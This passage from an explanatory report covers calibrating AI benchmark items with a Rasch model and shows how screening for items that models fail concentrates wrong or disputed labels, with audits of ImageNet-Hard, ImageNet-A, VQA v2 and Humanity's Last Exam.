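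P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

A model passes an item half the time if its ability equals the item's difficulty, 73% of the time if its ability is one unit higher, and 12% of the time if it is two units lower. Estimating ability this way accounts for item difficulty, so the estimate does not depend simply on how many hard items the test contains.

The researchers estimated each item's difficulty by running nine open models, with 4 to 72 billion parameters, on every item 40 times. They kept an item if at least one of the nine passed it between 20% and 80% of the time. The items cover four areas: refusing harmful requests, not refusing harmless ones, following instructions with constraints, and resisting pressure to agree with the user. The researchers place a new model on the scale by holding the difficulties fixed and estimating only the model's ability.

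Wang and colleagues tested the scale by leaving out each of the nine models in turn. The order of the items hardly changed, with rank correlations of at least 0.978. No omitted model's ability moved by more than 0.082 units, or about two percentage points on an item it passes half the time. This is good evidence that no single model determines the scale. The test is less informative about selection, because the researchers chose the items once, using all nine models, and kept them throughout.

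The Rasch model also assumes that an item's difficulty is the same for every model, and selecting items by one model's errors tends to break that assumption. Wang and colleagues' search procedure finds items that a given model passes about half the time. For the harmful-request items it found for a small DeepSeek model, the calibrated scale predicted an average pass rate of 83%. These items were harder for that model than its general ability implied, and a single difficulty value per item can't correct for that.

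The scale also has a limited range. Wang and colleagues tried it on five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters from families outside the panel. In 7 of the 20 combinations of model and area, the new model's ability was beyond that of all nine panel models. In such cases, the procedure searches for new items near the new model's level and has the panel attempt them. On harmful requests, the best panel model had an ability of 1.05, while Falcon-H1R-7B's estimated ability was 4.91 on a short adaptive test and 3.60 on the full set of items. With 47 new items added, the estimates were 3.12 and 3.28. These nearly agree, but the panel models probably fail most items at that level, so their answers provide little information about exactly how hard those items are.

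## Wrong and disputed labels among the hard examples

If the recorded answer to a question is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong on every attempt. A failure screen, meaning any rule that keeps the items models get wrong, therefore keeps these mislabeled questions along with the hard ones. Calibrating the items' difficulty afterwards does not help, because a mislabeled question gets rated as very difficult.

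### How the share of errors grows

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, gives a formula for the share of survivors with a wrong label:

θ = πc / f

Here π is the share of wrong labels in the whole pool, c is the share of wrongly labelled items that survive the screen, and f is the share of all items that survive. The formula follows from counting items. Out of N items, πN have a wrong label, πcN of those survive, and fN items survive in total.

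Suppose a pool has 10,000 items and 5% of the labels are wrong. A builder could screen it with weaker or stronger models:

| | Weaker models | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly labelled items they fail | 10% of 9,500 = 950 | 2% of 9,500 = 190 |
| Wrongly labelled items they fail | 60% of 500 = 300 | 50% of 500 = 250 |
| Survivors | 1,250 | 440 |
| Survivors with a wrong label | 24% | 57% |

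Filtering with the stronger models leaves fewer wrong labels, 250 instead of 300. Their share of the remaining examples still more than doubles, because the number of correctly labelled examples falls much faster.

Some wrongly labelled items drop out because a model's prediction matches the wrong label. A classifier may have learned the same mistake from its training data, and a model answering a multiple-choice question may match the wrong key by chance. When a model writes its own answer, it will rarely match a wrong key, so c should be close to 1.

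### Screening ImageNet after two relabellings

Measuring θ requires a pool whose true labels are known. Guo used the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, which two groups have relabelled. The main reference was ReImageNet, the data set from *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. Its seven trained annotators drew a box around every object a person notices on first viewing the image, and named the object's class. The second reference was ReaL, from 2020, whose raters accepted or rejected classes that models had proposed. An original label counts as wrong if its class is not among those the annotators found.

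Guo ran 103 public classifiers on these images. Sixty-seven of the classifiers were trained on ImageNet's labels, 22 match images to text descriptions without training on those labels, and 14 were first trained on much larger image collections. A classifier fails an image when its top prediction differs from the original label. Guo varied how many classifiers had to fail an image and how many different crops of it each one saw.

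The results for two of the screens are below. The last two columns follow from Guo's counts:

| Screen | Images kept | Wrong labels among them | Wrongly labelled images kept | Correctly labelled images kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 11.1% | 100% | 100% |
| One ResNet-50 fails | 23.5% | 28% | 59% | 19% |
| All 66 supervised classifiers fail | 3.8% | 61% | 21% | 1.6% |

(One of the 67 supervised classifiers finished too late for the main analysis.) ReaL's figures are higher, at 15.7% for the whole set and 69% for the strictest screen.

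Of the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong, a further 26% have a correct label but show several labelled objects, so a classifier may have named one of the others. Only 11% are correctly labelled pictures of a single object, which are the examples a benchmark builder hopes to collect.

Retesting doesn't expose wrong labels, because a wrong label causes the same failure every time. On eight new random crops, the classifiers predicted the original label for only 0.7% of the surviving examples. With AdversarialQA, retraining the selecting model showed which failures were due to chance, but not which were due to wrong labels.

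A strict screen works much like a tool for finding label errors. Guo ranked the images by the classifiers' average confidence in the original label and took the lowest-ranked ones, as many as the strictest screen had kept. Of these, 58% had wrong labels, and 77% were also among the images that screen had kept. Researchers also use low confidence to find suspect labels on a data map. They then recheck those labels, whereas the builder of a hard benchmark publishes such examples as test items.

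*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) used model failures to check the answer key for 73 multiple-choice questions from statistics exams. The researchers reread every question that at most one model had answered correctly and found two with the wrong answer in the key, both in a high-school exam. The other questions they reread were difficult, depended on an image, or referred to other questions that the models had not seen.

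### Predicting the error rate from the number of survivors

On ImageNet, the error rate depended mostly on how few images survived, whichever way Guo tightened the screen. The relation is close to a power law, c = e^a · f^β. Putting this into the formula gives

θ = π · e^a · f^(β−1)

For screens that require more classifiers to fail, a is 0.389 and β is 0.581, so each halving of f multiplies the error rate by 2^0.419, or 1.34. The error rate rises faster when one classifier is given more attempts, by a factor of 1.49 per halving.

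ImageNet-D, a benchmark of generated images, kept images that four models misclassified. When Guo applied a similar four-model rule to ImageNet's validation set, 10.8% of the images remained. The curve predicts 0.111 × e^0.389 × 0.108^(−0.419), or about 42%, wrong labels among them, and the measured share was 41.4%.

Guo fitted the curve using only the 66 supervised classifiers and then tried it elsewhere. For 394 screens built from the other two groups of classifiers, its predictions were off by 2.4 points on average. That is impressive, but these were new models on the same images. Other tests gave mixed results:

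| Screen | Measured | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-D's rule, on ImageNet | 41.4% | 41.5% |
| ImageNet-Hard's rule, on ImageNet | 53.6% | 47.3% |
| ImageNet-A's rule, on 200 ImageNet classes | 24.1% | 60.4% |
| One ResNet-50 fails, on ImageNet-V2 | 27% | 27% |
| All 66 classifiers fail, on ImageNet-V2 | 67% | 46% |

ImageNet-V2 is a set of 10,000 photographs that other researchers collected using ImageNet's original procedure. On this set, the curve was accurate for the mildest screen but far too low for the strictest.

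It was also too low for strict screens on CIFAR-10, where only 0.8% of the labels disagree with the most common human answer. The best classifier on that dataset gets 0.8% of the images wrong, so strict screens keep very few correctly labelled images. The strictest screens built from such classifiers kept between 13 and 36 images, and about half of those had wrong labels. Builders usually use failure screens when models have nearly solved a dataset, which is also when the remaining failures are most likely to be label errors.

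### ImageNet-Hard

The replays show what a rule does to ImageNet's images, but a released benchmark may use other images and go through further cleaning. Guo therefore audited two benchmarks directly.

ImageNet-Hard has 10,980 images that CLIP ViT-L/14, a model that matches images to text, misclassified in every one of 324 zoomed crops. Its builders removed 2,280 images with debatable labels and estimated from an inspection that 14.7% of the remaining labels were wrong. About half of the images come from ImageNet's validation set, so Guo matched 5,646 of them to their originals and looked up their labels in ReImageNet. Of the 5,464 with a clear annotation, 32% show no object from any class that ImageNet-Hard accepts as the answer.

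The other half consists largely of sketches and of photographs from ObjectNet, a set of household objects in unusual positions. One volunteer labelled 200 of these images without seeing any model's answer, reached a decision on 143, and judged the existing label wrong for 41% of those. The same person had missed 4 of 14 wrong labels on control images with known answers, and correcting for this raises the estimate to 0.41 / (1 − 4/14), or 57%. Both figures are much less certain than the 32%, because the control set was tiny and because ObjectNet's labels record what the photographer placed in front of the camera, so some labels judged wrong may be correct for objects that are unrecognisable in the photograph.

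### Two benchmarks without the excess

ImageNet-A also began with a failure screen. Its builders collected photographs from the web, kept those that ResNet-50 classifiers got wrong in ten crops, and then had people select clear pictures of a single object. The same volunteer labelled 200 of its images and could decide on 140, of which 10% had wrong labels (95% interval 5–16%). That rate is no higher than the 11.1% in ImageNet as a whole. The 60 undecided images leave some doubt, because the rate across all 200 would be 7% if their labels were all right and 37% if they were all wrong.

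*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* reaches a compatible figure by a different method, using images on which GPT-5.4 and the image-text model SigLIP2 agree about the class. In ImageNet-A, the label differed from the models' shared answer on 14.8% of these images. For the same classes in ImageNet, the shared answer was wrong on 2.6%. Treating the difference as label errors gives at least 433 wrong labels, or 5.8% of the benchmark. This estimate assumes that the two models make the same mistake no more often on ImageNet-A than on ordinary photographs, which is doubtful for pictures chosen because a classifier had failed on them.

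Human selection is the most likely reason for the low rate. When Guo applied ImageNet-A's rule to ImageNet without human selection, the share of wrong labels rose from 6.5% to 24.1%, so the screen alone selects for wrong labels. That share is lower than the curve predicts because the classifier could choose only among ImageNet-A's 200 classes. With all 1,000 classes, the screen kept three times as many images, but the share of wrong labels was similar, at 28%. Restricting the classes removed the classifier's mistakes on correctly and wrongly labelled images at about the same rate, which makes the screen look stricter than it is.

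This screen also found images that were hard for reasons other than a wrong label. In the correctly labelled images it kept, the object typically filled 21% of the picture, compared with 44% across those classes.

The second exception comes from VQA v2, a visual question answering dataset that has ten human answers per question and uses the most common one as the official answer. Guo called an answer disputed if fewer than five of the ten people had given it. By that definition, 19% of all questions had disputed answers, compared with 66% of the questions that all six tested models failed. The ImageNet curve predicted the shares of disputed answers with an average error of 1.6 percentage points, although a disputed answer is not the same as a wrong one.

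Disputed answers were less common in AdVQA than in VQA v2 (10.5% against 19.2%). Guo had expected the opposite, because AdVQA's writers composed questions to fool a live model. AdVQA's builders showed each question to two or three other people and kept it only if at least two judged that it could be answered from the image. Guo suggests that this check removed the ambiguous questions. Guo proposed this explanation after seeing the result, and the two datasets also differ in their images and writers. But the explanation is consistent with Adversarial NLI, where checkers threw out about half of the apparent model errors.

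### Scores and ranks after correction

Wrong labels lower scores, but how much correcting them raises scores depends on which answers are accepted. On the ImageNet half of ImageNet-Hard, Guo first accepted both the original label and the classes ReImageNet had found. The best classifier's score rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. Guo then accepted only the classes ReImageNet had found and excluded images that contain no ImageNet class. On this smaller set, the same classifier's score rose from 64.3% to 65.3%, a change that could be due to chance.

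The second gain is so small because correcting the labels both raised and lowered the classifier's score. It turned 26% of the classifier's former errors into correct answers, which added about 9 points. It also turned 13% of the former successes into errors, because the predicted class is not in the picture, and this removed about 8 points. A benchmark builder who rechecks only the items that models fail would correct the first kind of labeling mistake and miss the second.

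Relabelling ImageNet raises measured accuracy more for models that did not learn from its original labels. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* compared accuracy on the whole validation set before and after relabelling, accepting any class present in the image. GPT-5.4 rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, and two other language models that accept images gained similar amounts. The supervised classifiers gained at most 1.2 points, and the strongest, EVA-02, stayed at 91%. Some of EVA-02's accuracy on the original labels probably came from reproducing patterns in how ImageNet was labelled.

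Ranks changed less than scores. Under the stricter scoring of ImageNet-Hard, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between the old and new order of the 103 classifiers was 0.93, and no top-ten model moved more than two places. CLIP ViT-L/14, the selecting model, ranked last before correction and third from last when Guo added the new classes to the accepted answers, so wrong labels explain little of its disadvantage.

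Conclusions about a whole group of models can be more fragile. On ImageNet-Hard, the 22 image-text models scored 3.7 points lower than expected for supervised classifiers with the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet. With corrected labels, they scored 2.1 points higher than expected. But many of those corrections came from two language models that served as judges. On the half with human corrections, the group scored 12.5 points below expectation before correction and 8.4 points below after it.

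Correctly labelled survivors are still hard. Guo took the 5,735 validation images that at least 50 of the 66 supervised classifiers got wrong and kept those that both relabellings confirmed as showing only the labelled class. The 36 classifiers that had played no part in the screen scored as follows:

| Images | Number | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All validation images | 50,000 | 79% |
| Failed by at least 50 of 66 classifiers | 5,735 | 22% |
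| The same, with confirmed labels | 444 | 44% |

Confirming the labels recovered 22 of the 57 points lost, about two fifths, but the other 35 points reflected real difficulty. However, only 8% of the screened images passed the check. A less strict rule that accepted images with several objects, and scored them properly, would keep more.

### The answer key of Humanity's Last Exam

Exact-answer questions entered Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) only if every model on the screening panel failed them, which is almost certain when the answer key is wrong. If 3% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key and all of those passed the screen, they would make up 16% (3% × 70,000 / 13,000) of the 13,000 questions sent to expert review. This is only an illustration, because contributors could try a question several times and reviewers later rejected many questions. But it shows how careful contributors could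 still produce many wrong answers in the key.

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* describes the organisers' own audit. Students from leading American universities fully solved 200 questions, and the organisers, the auditors and each question's author discussed every suspected error until they agreed. The organisers used the results to find and fix similar faults, such as answers that depended on rounding, and then audited another 200 questions. They put the final rate of expert disagreement at 15.4%. With a sample of 200, the 95% interval is about 10% to 20%.

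FutureHouse, an outside research organisation, arrived at a higher figure for the exam's biology and chemistry questions. It combined human review with AI analysis and concluded that the published literature contradicts about 29% of the answers or shows them to be misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

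In reply, the organisers report their own review of a biology, chemistry and health subset, with several expert reviewers per question. The experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers, or 25% when a single reviewer's objection was enough to include a question. Much of the dispute is therefore about how many reviewers must object before an answer is considered wrong.

They also give three reasons why a single outside reviewer may be mistaken. The reviewer may not know the decisive source, which in some cases was a paper several decades old. Some answers come from a contributor's own experiments and do not appear in the literature. Some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible option, while reviewers looked for proof that the option was true. The first and third reasons are fair, but the second is weaker because if nobody else can check an answer, we learn little about a model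 when its answer differs.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged the question, the answer and the written solution, several models made eight attempts each, and the team's own experts made the decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged. When a fault looked repairable, two expert teams each proposed a correction that preserved what the question was meant to test, and a final reviewer chose one or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The team labelled the remaining 689 "uncertain" because it could not establish whether they were valid.

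These numbers do not mean that nearly three quarters of the exam is wrong. Many revisions fixed only the written solution, which does not affect scores, or the notation. The uncertain group partly reflects the auditors' expertise, since they attempted repairs only in mathematics, the natural sciences, medicine and computing. The scores give a better idea of how many faults matter. They cover text-only questions, and "repaired" means that the question or its answer changed:

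| Model | HLE, original | HLE, corrected | Repaired questions, before | Repaired questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

For most models, the gain on the whole exam is about 26% of the gain on the repaired questions. If the gain comes entirely from those questions, they make up roughly a quarter of the text-only exam. That share is above the organisers' estimate and close to FutureHouse's, and it leaves out any errors among the uncertain questions. As on ImageNet-Hard, the scores rose a lot but the order of the models stayed the same.

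After correction, several models did better on the repaired questions than on the others. GPT-5.2 scored 52.5% on them, which implies about 40% on the rest, and for Grok the figures are 43% and 24%. This would be expected if easier questions got past the panel only because their answer keys were wrong. But the auditors could also see model answers, which may have biased some corrections towards the answers models tend to give. Zhai and colleagues state that experts always made the final decision, but they did not test for this bias.

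### Errors, disagreements and their repair

One of the corrected HLE questions is about speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each token. The question is what share of the tokens is accepted if both are the same model. The original answer was slightly less than 1, because graphics processors round numbers differently in the two steps. The corrected answer is exactly 1, which is correct in theory. Zhai and colleagues treat the original answer as an error, but an engineer could defend it, and the fault may be that the question was unclear about whether it meant theory or practice.

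*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* shows a photograph labeled "pier" that contains a suspension bridge and no pier, so it needs a new label. No single label would fix the VQA v2 question about why an animal has its stripe. The official answer is "photoshop", which one person in ten gave, while others said "heredity", "painted" or "zebra". Phang and colleagues' AFLite survivors, on which annotators agreed less often, probably include both wrong labels and disputed ones.

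Re-annotation fixes plain errors, but one round is rarely enough. ReImageNet and ReaL match on whether the original label is right for 86% of the images. The original label is marked wrong in at least one of them for nearly 9,900 images, but in both for only 3,008. ReImageNet's annotators also revised their own labels. On a set of difficult images where GPT-4o's answer differed from theirs, they adopted or added its answer in about half of the cases. Some labels need knowledge that ordinary annotators lack. The annotators found that a snake labeled "Saharan horned viper" was a sidewinder, a near-identical American species, after tracing the photograph to a biologist in Utah.

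Label distributions are useful when annotators really disagree. With many answers per item, a benchmark can give credit for any common answer, or score models on the whole distribution, as Phang and colleagues suggest. VQA's metric accepts any answer that at least three of the ten people gave. This makes scoring fairer, but selecting the questions that models fail can still produce a set of mostly disputed ones. When Guo used this more generous rule to decide which questions the models had failed, 77% of those that all six failed were disputed. A distribution also can't reveal a mistake that most annotators share, as they might with the snake.

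Having experts check a random sample of the examples that survive selection takes little work and shows how far to trust the benchmark score, though it doesn't repair any items. If they find 48 wrong labels in a sample of 200, the estimated error rate is 24%, give or take about 6 points, and a model that answered everything correctly would score only about 76%. The builder can then decide whether to check the rest.

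So far, people have to do this audit, or at least calibrate it. Guo had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol judge labels and counted a label as wrong if both marked it wrong. In a sample of ImageNet-Hard's ImageNet images, they flagged 17% of the labels, but 32% were wrong. On ImageNet-A, they found one of the 14 wrong labels that the volunteer had found. Guo's curve gives a first estimate of the share of wrong labels from the number of survivors alone, with a stated range of 4 percentage points either way. That range applies only to ImageNet's validation images, so for a new pool the builder still has to label a sample.
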